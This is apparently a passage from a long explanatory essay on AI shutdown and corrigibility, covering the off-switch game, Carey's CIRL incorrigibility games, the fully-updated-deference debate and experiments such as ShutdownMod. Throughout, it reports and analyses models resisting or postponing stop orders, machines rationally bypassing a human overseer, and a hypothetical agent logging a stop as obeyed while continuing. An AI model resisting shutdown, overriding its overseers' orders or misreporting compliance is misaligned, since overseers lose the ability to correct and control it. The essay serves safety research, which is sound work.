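Acting is still worth 1, so deferring is better as long as *e* is below 6/13, or about 46 per cent. The person can be wrong almost half the time and the machine should still ask her. But this tolerance shrinks quickly as the machine becomes more confident:

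| Machine's probability that *U* is +10 | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate above which acting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A machine that is certain that its plan is worth +10 expects to lose 10*e* by deferring. This calculation uses only the machine's own probabilities, so the result is the same whether or not its confidence is justified. If the plan is actually bad in 30 per cent of cases, the machine will still act every time and average 1, although it could have averaged 7 by asking a reliable person.

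Real people probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore give the person a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−*U*/β)) of allowing a plan, where *U* is the plan's value to her and a higher β means more erratic decisions. With β at 10, she would stop the good plan in the example 27 per cent of the time and allow the bad one 12 per cent of the time. Deferring to her would still be worth about 4.4, well above the 1 expected from acting without deferring.

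They also derive a general formula for a machine whose belief about *U* follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Its gain from deferring is

σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π is the person's probability of allowing a plan, and π′ is how fast that probability rises as the plan gets better. Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules what the machine would have done alone. The first term is the benefit of her decision depending on the plan's quality, and the second is the loss that overruling would cause if it were unrelated to that quality. With the toddler, σ² is small because the car has little doubt that it should drive safely to school, and π′ is close to zero because the toddler cannot tell good driving from bad. The gain is therefore negative, and the car does better to keep driving.

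In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), Wängberg and colleagues dropped the assumptions about the bell curve and the person's errors. They found that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics, whatever the pattern of belief and irrationality. Their model assumes that an irrational person always picks the worse option. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon call this unrealistic in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025). The error rate *e* in the example has the same weakness.

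In Benavoli and colleagues' own version, the person sends the machine information about her preferences, and the machine learns from it before choosing. They prove that if her rationality is limited, the machine will stay under her supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what she wants. An ordinary neural network that outputs a single best guess does not do this. They also show that people can look less rational than they are. Someone who must choose between two options she cannot compare may choose differently the next time, and the machine may treat this as an error. In the off-switch game, that would weaken its reason to defer to her.

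Designers could try to keep the machine deferential by making it very unsure of itself, but this would make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a machine that serves many customers and receives a noisy signal of what each one wants. Its decisions were most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence. More uncertainty gave it a stronger reason to defer but made its decisions less valuable, especially when it had more plans to choose from.

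*Should Robots Be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) showed that if a person is not perfectly rational, a robot that infers her underlying preferences and acts on them can always do better than one that follows her orders literally. However, the robot needs a good model of her. The paper also studied how performance degrades when the robot is wrong about how rational she is or which features of the outcome she cares about. It concluded that robots might decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience.

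### What the machine has to be unsure about

When a person gives a stop order, the machine has to decide whether she is more likely to be right or mistaken. Suppose she errs 10 per cent of the time. If the machine started with a 30 per cent probability that its plan was bad, her order raises that to 79 per cent, and going ahead now has an expected value of about −14. If it started with 1 per cent, the same order raises the probability to only 8 per cent. Going ahead still has an expected value of 7.5, so the machine will conclude that she has probably made a mistake. The results differ only because of the machine's prior, the probabilities it assigned before the order arrived.

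Uncertainty also does not help if the machine rules out the possibility that its plan is harmful. Suppose it thinks the plan's value, *U*, is either +5 or +10 and has no idea which, when the true value is −20. Because it is certain that *U* is positive, it expects to gain nothing by asking.

The agent that clears duplicates out of the customer database could easily be in this position. It might be unsure how much the company values a tidy database but assign zero probability to the clean-up destroying good records. It would then have to conclude that the engineer's message was a mistake. So the theorem gives a machine reason to accept a stop order only for the kinds of error it already considers possible. If its reward function, the formula that scores its results, is wrong in a way it considers impossible, it no longer has that reason.

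Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, points out that people must also be able to judge well whether to shut the system down, and must then act on that judgement. They may find an advanced system hard to assess, and they may be tempted to keep it running because it is useful. In the off-switch game, a machine that announces its plan goes ahead if it hears no objection, so a person who stays silent because she has not understood the plan provides no safeguard.

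### When the person and the machine know different things

In the original game, the person knows everything the machine knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption and found that a machine can have reason to bypass a perfectly rational person even though both want the same result.

They give the example of an assistant that deletes files. The user's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has received a piece of code that works on only one of the versions, and only the assistant knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these values:

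| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks. A user with version 1.0 cannot tell which type of code she is approving, and the average of +3 and −5 is negative, so she refuses. A user with version 2.0 approves, because the average of −1 and +5 is positive. The overall average is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4. This is the best the two can do, so an assistant that works perfectly for the user will sometimes run code without giving her the chance to stop it.

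The obvious remedy is for the assistant to tell her which type of code it has, so that she can approve only the code that works on her computer. The average would then be (3 + 0 + 0 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the machine can communicate everything it has observed, it can always defer without loss. Likewise, if one side already knows everything the other knows, that side can make every decision, even if neither has complete information. That side can be the machine, in which case it has no need to ask the person.

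One might expect that giving the person more information would always make the machine defer more, but Garber and colleagues found a counterexample. It has three versions of the operating system and two types of code:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the user sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant does best to ask about both types, and the average payoff is 1. If she sees the whole number, it does best to run type A without asking. Asking less often makes each question more informative, because she then knows that it concerns type B and can refuse in the one case that would lose 5. The average rises to 4/3. If the assistant still asked about both types, she would not know which one she was approving, and the average would be 7/6.

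Partial communication can also make the machine wait less often. Garber and colleagues construct games in which letting the machine send one more kind of message changes its best policy from always waiting to almost never waiting. They raise the possibility that such examples are rare in practice, and their model covers only a single decision with a rational person who can give feedback without any loss. In all of these games, the machine's refusal to wait raises the payoff for both sides, so it is not a failure by the model's measure. But Garber and colleagues warn that this payoff may not capture everything people care about.

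The main worry for an emergency stop is that the machine has to estimate who knows more. The database agent has seen every record and the engineer may have looked at only a handful, so by that measure the agent knows far more. But the engineer has read customers' complaints that the agent has not seen and may not know exist. A machine that underestimates what the person knows will bypass her for reasons that look sound in the theory.

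### When the machine has learned all it can

In the off-switch game, the machine can learn about *U* only by waiting for the person to decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that other sources of information could change its incentives. For example, the machine might disable its switch, find out more and then decide for itself.

In the worked example, suppose that the machine can discover *U* by its own research, which reduces the value of the outcome by *k*. It would then go ahead only with good plans, which is worth 7 − *k*. Deferring to the person is worth 7 − 13*e*, so the machine does better without her whenever *k* is less than 13*e*. If she errs 10 per cent of the time, the research makes her decision redundant whenever *k* is less than 1.3.

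The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, has turned this into a general objection called fully updated deference. A machine is fully updated when it has learned everything it expects to learn about what people want, and it then has no further reason to defer to them. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains the objection and includes replies by Stuart Russell, who co-invented the off-switch game, along with Yudkowsky's answers.

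In the essay's example, a machine thinks that people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples, each with equal probability. It starts to make blue paperclips, and a programmer lunges for the off switch. The machine now rules out blue paperclips. If making the right product scores 100, guessing between the other two would score 50 on average. If the machine lets the programmer switch it off, people will pursue what they want themselves, which it might expect to score 60. If these were its only options, it would accept the stop. But it could also resist, ask people which product they want, and score 100. If people want neither paperclips nor staples, resisting is a disaster, and asking them which they prefer will not reveal the mistake.

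Yudkowsky argues that the machine will stop deferring, even if it still has doubts, once it no longer expects new evidence to settle them. It can also foresee that point and resist a shutdown now so that it is still running when that point arrives.

Russell's main reply is that the example depends on a bad prior. The machine can be so badly wrong only if its designers gave zero probability to everything except paperclips and staples. With a broad prior, it would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. He adds that staying switched on to gather information is also a plan, so the off-switch game applies to it. He sees no problem with staying on if it is guaranteed to be harmless, but if it might do harm, for example because the machine is blocking a railway line, the machine should announce that plan too and let people decide.

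Russell also argues that a small error need not be a disaster. If the machine's goal differs from the true one by 0.1 per cent, and people get 99.9 per cent of what they could have had, they would probably still do far better than they would on their own. Yudkowsky doubts that the error would be small. He expects that any rule for learning human preferences that anyone can currently state would leave the machine's final estimate far from the truth, and that pursuing this estimate would destroy everything people value. He accepts that such a rule is probably much simpler to write down than the preferences themselves, but he says the finished machine will not let anyone correct an error in it.

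A defender of the game can also accept that a fully updated machine would sometimes refuse to stop. If it has learned people's preferences correctly, refusing serves them, just as the car serves the toddler by driving on. Full updating may be a long way off. When a mistake would do great harm, even a small remaining doubt can justify asking more questions, and the machine would keep deferring in the meantime.

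As *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* concludes, the two sides seem to disagree mainly about whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that no evidence would correct. Russell's reply is convincing when the machine's prior gives the truth some probability. But an emergency stop also has to work when the designers or the training process have left the truth out of that prior. The machine will then explain away the orders that should correct it, so the objection's focus on the assistance game's weakest case seems right. Benavoli and colleagues propose giving the shutdown instruction absolute priority over every other task, so that compliance would no longer depend on the machine's uncertainty about human preferences.

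It is also unclear how to build the uncertainty that the off-switch game requires into today's AI systems. Developers train a language model by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs score well, and this process has no obvious place for a probability distribution over what people want. Russell replies that this is a problem only for systems based on deep learning, and that future systems may combine deep learning with methods that designers can program more directly. The off-switch game describes why a well-designed machine would have reason to accept a stop order, but experiments are needed to find out whether any particular current language model responds that way.

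## How an error in the machine's goals defeats the stop order

In the off-switch game, a machine has reason to accept a stop order if it may be wrong in a way that it already considers possible. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) examined machines with an error that they do not consider possible, and found that the mistake that makes a stop order necessary can also make the machine ignore it. The off-switch game belongs to a family of models called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which the machine learns what a person wants from her behaviour. MIRI, where Ryan Carey was an assistant research fellow, presented his work as a response to *The Off-Switch Game* in an August 2017 announcement, *New paper*.

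### A game with a hidden sign error

Carey adapted his game from one that Milli and colleagues used to study obedient robots. At each step the person recommends an action, and the machine decides whether to take it. The machine has a formula for what she wants, with one number missing, and it estimates that number from her recommendations. Carey's main change was to let the formula itself be wrong.

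The missing number, θ (theta), is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The machine chooses between a safe plan and a risky plan. The safe plan is worth 1 to the person whatever θ is. The risky plan is worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. In 90 per cent of cases the machine has this formula. In the other 10 per cent its formula has a sign error and values the risky plan at 2 + 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and 54 if θ is 1. The machine always treats its formula as correct.

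A machine with the correct formula assumes that the person makes a random recommendation less than 1 per cent of the time and otherwise recommends the best action. If she recommends the safe plan, it infers that θ is probably 1 and follows her advice. A machine with the sign error takes the risky plan whatever she recommends, because 2 and 54 are both more than 1. This does no harm if θ is 0, but if θ is 1 the person loses 50. The sign error and a θ of 1 occur together in 0.1 × 0.5 = 5 per cent of cases, which lowers the average result by 2.5. The person can never gain more than 2, so the other cases cannot make up for this loss.

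Carey then lets the person recommend shutting down after the machine has started the risky plan but before the plan takes effect. Shutting down is worth 0, and the machine still decides whether to do it. A machine with the sign error expects 2 or 54 if it continues and 0 if it stops, so it continues, and the average result for the person remains negative.

In the next version Carey hard-codes the machine to shut down when she orders it to, and leaves every other decision to the machine. The person can now recommend the safe plan and order a stop if the machine starts on the risky one. This brings her 1 from a sound machine and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. She can do better still if she uses what she knows about θ and lets the risky plan go ahead when it is good. By the rules of Carey's game, her best results are then:

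| Machine's formula | θ | Probability | Machine decides whether to stop | Hard-coded stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 45% | 2 | 2 |
| Correct | 1 | 45% | 1 | 1 |
| Sign error | 0 | 5% | 2 | 2 |
| Sign error | 1 | 5% | −50 | 0 |
| **Average** | | | **−1.05** | **1.45** |

If the machine could ignore the person's stop order, she would do better never to switch it on. With the hard-coded stop, she gets almost 1.5, the average she would get if sign errors never happened.

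In this game a sound machine would obey a stop order, but it never needs one because it has already followed the advice to take the safe plan. The person has to order a stop only when the machine is faulty and θ is 1. So although 90 per cent of the machines would obey a stop order, no machine that receives one obeys it. In the arithmetic of shared failure, *c*, the share of faults that also disable the safeguard, is 1.

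### Why more evidence does not help

One might expect a machine that learns from people to eventually realize that something is wrong, because the person has advised against the risky plan, has told the machine to stop, and could repeat the order a hundred times.

But according to the faulty formula, the risky plan is best whether θ is 0 or 1. The machine therefore expects her to favour the plan in both cases and can explain her stop order only as one of her rare random choices. Such a choice is equally unlikely for both values of θ, so the machine learns nothing from the order about which value is correct. It still considers them equally likely, and continuing still has an expected value of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 54 = 28. Repeating the order has no effect for the same reason. As Carey puts it, the machine's estimate does not converge on the truth. This kind of learning only shifts probability among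 the possibilities the machine started with, and the truth was not one of them.

Milli and colleagues had earlier proved that a robot acting on its best estimate of someone's preferences will follow an order only if that order would be the best choice under some set of preferences the robot considers possible. They also ran simulations in which a person cared about ten features of an outcome. Robots whose models left out some of these features obeyed less often than they should have, and some did worse than a robot that followed every order. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more often than necessary, but still did better than the robot that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend making the model too complex rather than too simple.

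A machine with an error in its formula can still obey a stop order if it gives even a small probability to that particular error. Suppose Carey's faulty machine gave a probability of 1 in 1,000 to its formula having the wrong sign, and assumed that the person chose at random 1 per cent of the time. The person's recommendation of the safe plan would raise the probability that the formula was wrong and θ was 1 to about 9 per cent, and the machine would still start on the risky plan. The person's stop order would then raise the probability to about 97 per cent, and the machine would stop.

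However, the designers would have to think of the error beforehand. Carey argues that a machine could be reliably corrected in this way only if it was uncertain about everything that might matter, and that no computer could reason about all possible worlds and all possible values. Designers would have to use approximations, which could also contain mistakes.

Sign errors occur in practice. While one team was training a language model on people's ratings of its text, a change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. The raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings. With the sign reversed, those low ratings rewarded the model for writing such text, and it soon produced nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out only when the training had finished. The case differs from Carey's game because the model was not deciding whether to obey a stop order. But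 people could object only through the faulty reward, so more objections would have made matters worse. The raters needed a way to halt the training that did not depend on the reward.

### Two actions under one label

Milli and colleagues designed a test that might reveal a faulty model. For a trial period, the robot obeys every order and compares each one with the action it would have chosen if it had received only that order. If the model is sound, the two should nearly always match. If they often differ, the robot treats its model as incomplete and obeys every order from then on. In simulations with a trial of ten orders, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing from the model, and equally well when none were.

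The test would probably expose Carey's sign error if the game were repeated. A person for whom θ was 1 would keep recommending the safe plan, which the machine would never have chosen. Carey accepts that the test can prevent a bad plan if the rest of the machine's model works, but his second example is a machine that passes the test anyway.

In this example, a person repeatedly chooses between a better action and a worse one. The machine's model treats the two as a single action, and whenever the machine performs that action, it does the worse one. During the trial, it predicts that the person will choose this single action. Because it registers either choice as that action, its predictions are always correct. After the trial, it keeps doing the worse action indefinitely, so it never shuts down if shutting down is the better action, and there is no limit to the damage.

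The agent that clears duplicates out of the customer database could make this mistake. Suppose it files both "stop now" and "finish the queue, then stop" under the label "wind down", and always winds down by finishing the queue. When the engineer orders it to stop now, the agent records an order to wind down, keeps deleting until the queue is empty, and logs the order as obeyed. The agent would pass a test that relied on its own labels, but anyone who compared the times of the order and the last deletion would see the problem.

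The trial period is also weak because it tests only the orders people happen to give during it. If nobody orders a stop in that time, a perfect score is no evidence that the machine interprets stop orders correctly.

### What the button should depend on

People use a shutdown button when other safeguards have failed. Carey argues that the button should not depend on there being "zero critical errors" in the machine's initial beliefs, its reward function and the way it categorises actions. Some part of the system has to work for any button to stop it, but he wants that part to be as small and simple as possible.

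A stop order is more reliable when it depends on fewer components. Suppose it works only if 100 components are all free of critical errors, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing one. If the errors are independent, the stop fails in about 1 case out of 10. If it depends on only one of those components, it fails in 1 case out of 1,000. Real components are not equally reliable and their errors may be related, but a stop with fewer dependencies still has fewer ways to fail. Hard-coding the response to the order may not be enough, because a faulty machine may avoid the situations in which the button works, as Carey shows in further games.

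Adam Gleave, an AI safety researcher, was more sympathetic to CIRL in a comment on *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, an essay on the forum LessWrong that he had advised on. He pointed out that any method can fail if people implement it wrongly, so Carey's paper did not lead researchers to give up on CIRL. As far as he knew, CIRL's inventors had never believed it solved the problem under Carey's assumptions. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but it does not make a CIRL machine's willingness to stop a suitable final safeguard.

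Gleave regards wrong models as a serious problem. He imagines a machine that is convinced you love vanilla ice cream. If you ask for chocolate, it may decide that you are reluctant to admit to such plain tastes, and give you vanilla. The mistaken belief survives because the machine can blame your request on a flaw in your thinking. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites Carey for the similar point that a machine can resist correction because it starts with wrong beliefs about a person's values or about how rational she is.

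Carey assumed his numbers to show what is possible, and he does not estimate how common such errors are. The conclusion that the machine is not worth using depends on those numbers. If a fraction *f* of machines had the sign error and could ignore stop orders, the person's best average result would be 1.5 − 25.5*f*, which is negative only if *f* exceeds about 6 per cent. At 1 per cent the average would be about 1.25, and the machine would be worth using even without a hard-coded stop. But if the worst outcome were −5,000 instead of −50, a sign error in 1 machine out of 1,600 would make the average negative.

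No one knows how often such errors occur in real systems. The reversed ratings show that a sign error can happen, but a single incident can't show how common they are. It is also unclear what to count as an error in a language model, which has no written formula for people's preferences that could be checked for a wrong sign.

### Whether an emphatic request can get through

Thorstad is more optimistic that an agent would stop when asked. He is responding to a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can press its shutdown button, leave it alone, or prevent it from being pressed. Thornley proves that, under six assumptions, the agent will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed. Thorstad objects that this describes the agent's preferences before anyone has asked it to stop.

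Thorstad compares the agent to his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk. The dog's unconditional preference is to eat it, but its preference conditional on being told to drop it is the opposite, so it drops the thing when Thorstad tells it to. Thorstad argues that a request to shut down could change an agent's preference in the same way.

A desperate request to stop would change the agent's decision partly because the request is evidence of danger. Suppose an agent expects to gain 10 by continuing but sees a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe that would lose it 1,000. Continuing then has an expected value of about 9. If people make desperate requests to stop 50 times as often when a catastrophe is coming, such a request raises the probability of catastrophe to about 5 per cent. The expected value of continuing falls to about −38, so the agent stops. If people make such requests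 only three times as often before a catastrophe, the expected value falls only to about 7, and the agent continues.

An agent can also value obeying the request for its own sake. Thornley assumes that the agent cares only about the results of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself. Thorstad replies that an agent that cares about respecting people's wishes would see a difference between stopping when asked and defying the request, even if everything afterwards were the same.

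His argument works well when the agent does not know about a danger but would recognise it as bad. If the database agent does not know that relatives can share a surname and an address, but accepts that it might be deleting good records, an urgent message should make it stop. Carey's sound machine learns about θ from the person's advice in the same way.

A stop order works much less well when the machine is wrong about what counts as harm. If the person could somehow convince Carey's faulty machine that θ was 1, its estimate of the risky plan would rise from 28 to 54. An accurate warning that the machine believed would therefore give it even more reason to continue.

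A machine that valued obeying requests for its own sake might still stop, because that preference does not depend on predicting harm. Carey's faulty machine expects to gain 28 by ignoring the stop order, so it would stop if it valued obeying at more than 28. But the designers would have to instill this preference without error and make it strong enough to outweigh mistakes whose size they do not know. Thornley doubts that developers could easily train agents to be averse to tampering with their stop buttons. Thorstad replies that developers would need to train this aversion only if the agents were otherwise disposed to cause catastrophes and resist requests to stop.

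Emphasis does not help if the agent misreads the request. An agent that treats "stop now" as "finish the queue" will still finish the queue if the engineer types the order in capitals. Urgency might even make the agent trust the order less, because fraudulent messages are often urgent too.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) found signs of both reactions in current language models. They inserted stop orders into recordings of AI agents working on programming and other computer tasks, and had seven models respond. In one version the orders were plain text, and the models could not check who had sent them. The models disobeyed least often when the message said that a human overseer had requested an emergency halt (0.9 per cent of cases on one set of tasks and 3.1 per cent on another). They disobeyed most often when it said that the agent had used 95 per cent of its token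 budget, the amount of text it may process, and must stop immediately (20.6 and 31.1 per cent).

This fits Thorstad's argument, although the messages differed in more than their urgency. One model, Kimi K3, misread the budget warning's order to stop as a deadline and wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In the main version of the experiment, the models could check whether an order came from a trusted operator. On the second set of tasks, they still disobeyed an urgent order to stop because of a production failure 6.1 per cent of the time, one of the highest rates. Models that disobeyed such orders usually questioned whether the orders were genuine. A model's stated reason may not be the real cause of its behaviour, but urgency evidently does not have the same effect in every message.

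Thorstad acknowledges that his reply would fail for an agent that was "badly confused" about people's preferences or largely unconcerned with them, even when people stated them emphatically. He thinks anyone who expects such agents to cause an existential catastrophe has to give reasons to expect such agents in the first place. That is a reasonable demand in a debate about how likely the catastrophe is, and Carey's game gives no such reasons because it assumes the confusion. But the designer of an emergency stop has reason to consider badly confused agents even if most agents respond sensibly to warnings. People will seldom have to order the sensible agents to stop more than once, so badly confused agents will make up a larger share of the remaining emergencies.

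## What language models do when told to stop

Carey's faulty machine and Thorstad's responsive agent are hypothetical. Since 2025, researchers have also ordered real language models to stop partway through a task and counted how many do. Results vary a good deal between models, but the strongest current ones obey most orders. When a model carries on, it often first writes down a judgement, such as that the order looks fake or that the task matters more. These experiments give some direct evidence of how a model's judgement can keep it from stopping when ordered to.

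### The maths test

The best-known early experiment is the maths test that Schlatter and colleagues released in 2025 and published in a journal in 2026. The models o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 carried on working after a shutdown notice in about nine runs out of ten when they had no instruction about how to treat it.

The researchers then added instructions to allow the shutdown. Thorstad reports that a sentence in the user's message cut the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67 per cent when the researchers specified that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task. It fell to 2 per cent only when they gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

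Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* attributed the resistance to unclear instructions. The team ran each version of a similar test 1,000 times on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under its strict measure, the model counted as complying only if it asked for the next problem immediately, and failed if it first tried to hand in its answers.

| Version of the test | Runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
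|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning and an instruction to comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the order comes after the task is finished | 100% |

The clarified instructions also worked in all 500 runs on o3 and all 500 on o4-mini. After 1,000 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent. Google DeepMind also accepts that resistance could return in a modified test.

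Gemini 2.5 Pro writes out its reasoning before it acts, which gave the team a clue about the remaining failures. In the version with an advance warning, the model failed to comply in 16 per cent of runs. In 89 per cent of those failures, its written reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. One of the researchers compared this to an escape room, where a player who hears that taking the key will end the game may well assume that the announcement is part of the puzzle.

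One reader of the post was not satisfied with this explanation, because the original instruction was hardly ambiguous. Someone who has agreed to give up a pen during a maths quiz does not then hide it. Another reader thought that the model recognises that staying on is useful for almost any task, and that an explicit instruction merely outweighs this consideration. If so, developers can suppress any particular unwanted behaviour with an explicit instruction, but they cannot write one for every such behaviour in advance. The reply was that a model which puts shutdown first when told to is still under its users' control, and that the serious danger would come from goals carried from one task to the next.

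The two sides agreed that a general statement such as "your real goal is to obey the intent of the user" would probably not have removed the resistance. A defender of the study explained that the model did not know what the user intended in such a strange situation. Emergencies are often strange too, and a general instruction to obey leaves the model to work out whether the instruction applies.

BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, published a small replication that one participant completed in a week. With the original prompts, o4-mini resisted in about 15 of 100 runs, compared with 23 per cent in Schlatter and colleagues' results. With Google DeepMind's wording, it never resisted. A hundred runs are too few to rule out a failure rate of 2 or 3 per cent, but the wording clearly had an effect.

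Thorstad gives four reasons not to infer from the maths test that future systems would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. The test involved nothing harmful. It was a single study of a single task. When the models were instructed to comply, most of the remaining resistance came from one model out of thirteen, Grok 4, which already had a poor reputation for safety. Clearer instructions removed the effect in the models that Google DeepMind tested.

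These are good reasons not to predict a catastrophe from results on a maths test, but they are less reassuring about emergency stops. If a polite instruction fails and a more forceful one works, the stop depends on wording, and a person who has just discovered an emergency has no time to try several versions. Developers can prepare standing instructions beforehand, but they can test them only in situations they think of.

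### Noticing an order and acting on it

A model that carries on may not have noticed the order. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, measured noticing and stopping separately. An agent had to check a server's health by looking at its disk space, memory and workload, and then write a summary. After the agent's first or second command, an order to halt arrived either at the end of that command's output or in a separate message in the conversation.

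The older models GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did not stop in any of 40 runs, and went on to issue about two and a half more commands on average. Their final summaries never mentioned the order when it was in the command output, but always did when it came as a message, sometimes with an apology. In those 20 runs, the models had registered the order and finished the job anyway.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, stopped in 16 of 20 runs even though the order was in the command output. In a further test with simulated tools, it stopped in all 20 runs, while five other models, including the much newer Claude Sonnet 5, each stopped in at most 5 of 20.

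Munirathinam also tested orders not to start a task. GPT-4o-mini obeyed these in all 20 runs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in only 11. But GPT-4o-mini was the less obedient of the two during the task, so obedience to one kind of order doesn't reliably predict obedience to the other.

The samples are small and most of the models are old. Finishing a check of a server does no damage, and a person might have done the same. More importantly, the agents had no way to tell who had written the order. Text in a command's output can come from anyone, and developers train models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. An agent that ignores such an order may be behaving as its developers intended.

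### ShutdownMod

In the main version of ShutdownMod, Biyani and colleagues dealt with this ambiguity by letting the agent check the sender. A program cuts off each recording of an agent at work at a random point, inserts a stop order it has signed with a secret key, and prompts the model under test for its next reply. The agent's instructions identify the trusted operator by the fingerprint of the matching public key. The agent can stop, postpone the stop, refuse it, or request a signature check. If it requests the check, the program confirms that the order is genuine, and the agent then has to decide how to respond.

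The recordings came from three sets of tasks: bugs in real software projects (SWE-bench Verified), difficult command-line jobs (Terminal-Bench 2), and real conversations between programmers and a coding agent (SWE-chat). The researchers took 50 tasks from each set and tested seven models with six kinds of order at ten points in every recording, for a total of 63,000 trials. The orders were the emergency halt, the production failure and the budget warning, plus a plain request to stop, a scheduled shutdown and a notice that the requesting team had cancelled the task.

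A reply counted as non-compliant if the model postponed or refused the stop, or issued another command for the task. The overall non-compliance rates were 0.8 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2 and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat.

| Model | Non-compliance, SWE-bench Verified | Non-compliance, Terminal-Bench 2 | Non-compliance, SWE-chat | No stop registered, Terminal-Bench 2 |
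|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 26.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 28.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 5.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% | 1.2% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.03% | 0.3% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 6.1% |

The last column is larger because it includes replies that were neither a valid stop nor a recognised attempt to continue, such as empty or wrongly formatted ones. Biyani and colleagues do not count these as non-compliance, which is fair if the aim is to measure resistance, but these failures still matter to an operator who needs the agent to stop. On Terminal-Bench 2, almost 10 per cent of all orders failed to produce a valid stop. The figure was 6 per cent for Fable 5, which never openly disobeyed on that benchmark.

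The most capable models had resisted most often in the maths test, but ShutdownMod shows little sign of that pattern. In a separate run with 19 models, the researchers sent only the plain request to stop, without a signature, during 50 SWE-bench tasks. Qwen 3.5 9B, a small model, failed to stop in 78 per cent of cases, while Claude Opus 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol always stopped. Claude Sonnet 5 failed in 44 per cent, even though Anthropic also makes Opus 5 and Fable 5, so knowing the developer doesn't help much to predict whether a model will stop either.

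These figures all describe a model's next reply to a recorded history. The researchers blocked every task command, so a non-compliant agent did no damage, and an agent that replied with the command to stop did not have to shut down a running process. The results don't show what would have happened over the next few minutes in a live system.

### The reasons that models give

Biyani and colleagues used another language model to sort the explanations in the non-compliant replies:

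| Stated reason | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order looks suspicious | 7.8% | 38.6% | 20.7% |
| The task comes first | 12.0% | 22.0% | 25.8% |
| The work is nearly finished | 14.4% | 5.4% | 8.0% |
| The model agrees to stop but chooses "postpone" | 1.8% | 0% | 18.5% |
| The order is a deadline | 4.2% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| No reason | 52.1% | 23.9% | 9.1% |
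| Other | 7.8% | 9.3% | 17.1% |

Most of these explanations are judgements about the situation, which a stop button on a factory machine does not require. A model that calls the order suspicious is judging the sender, while one that puts the task first accepts the order as genuine but gives the job more weight. In one case, Kimi K3 checked the signature on a scheduled shutdown, found it valid and still postponed the stop because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted".

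A model can also misread the order, as Kimi K3 did when it mistook the budget warning for a deadline. The models that agreed to stop and then chose "postpone" resemble the database agent that treats "stop now" as "wind down". Their explanations alone would suggest that they had obeyed.

The reasons for disobeying varied with the order. On Terminal-Bench 2, models that disobeyed a production-failure order called it suspicious 71 per cent of the time, whereas those that disobeyed a scheduled shutdown most often put the task first. On all three sets, models disobeyed least often when notified that the task had been cancelled. These notices also stated that nobody would use the agent's changes, which left little reason to finish. This fits Google DeepMind's finding that models always stopped when they had no unfinished task.

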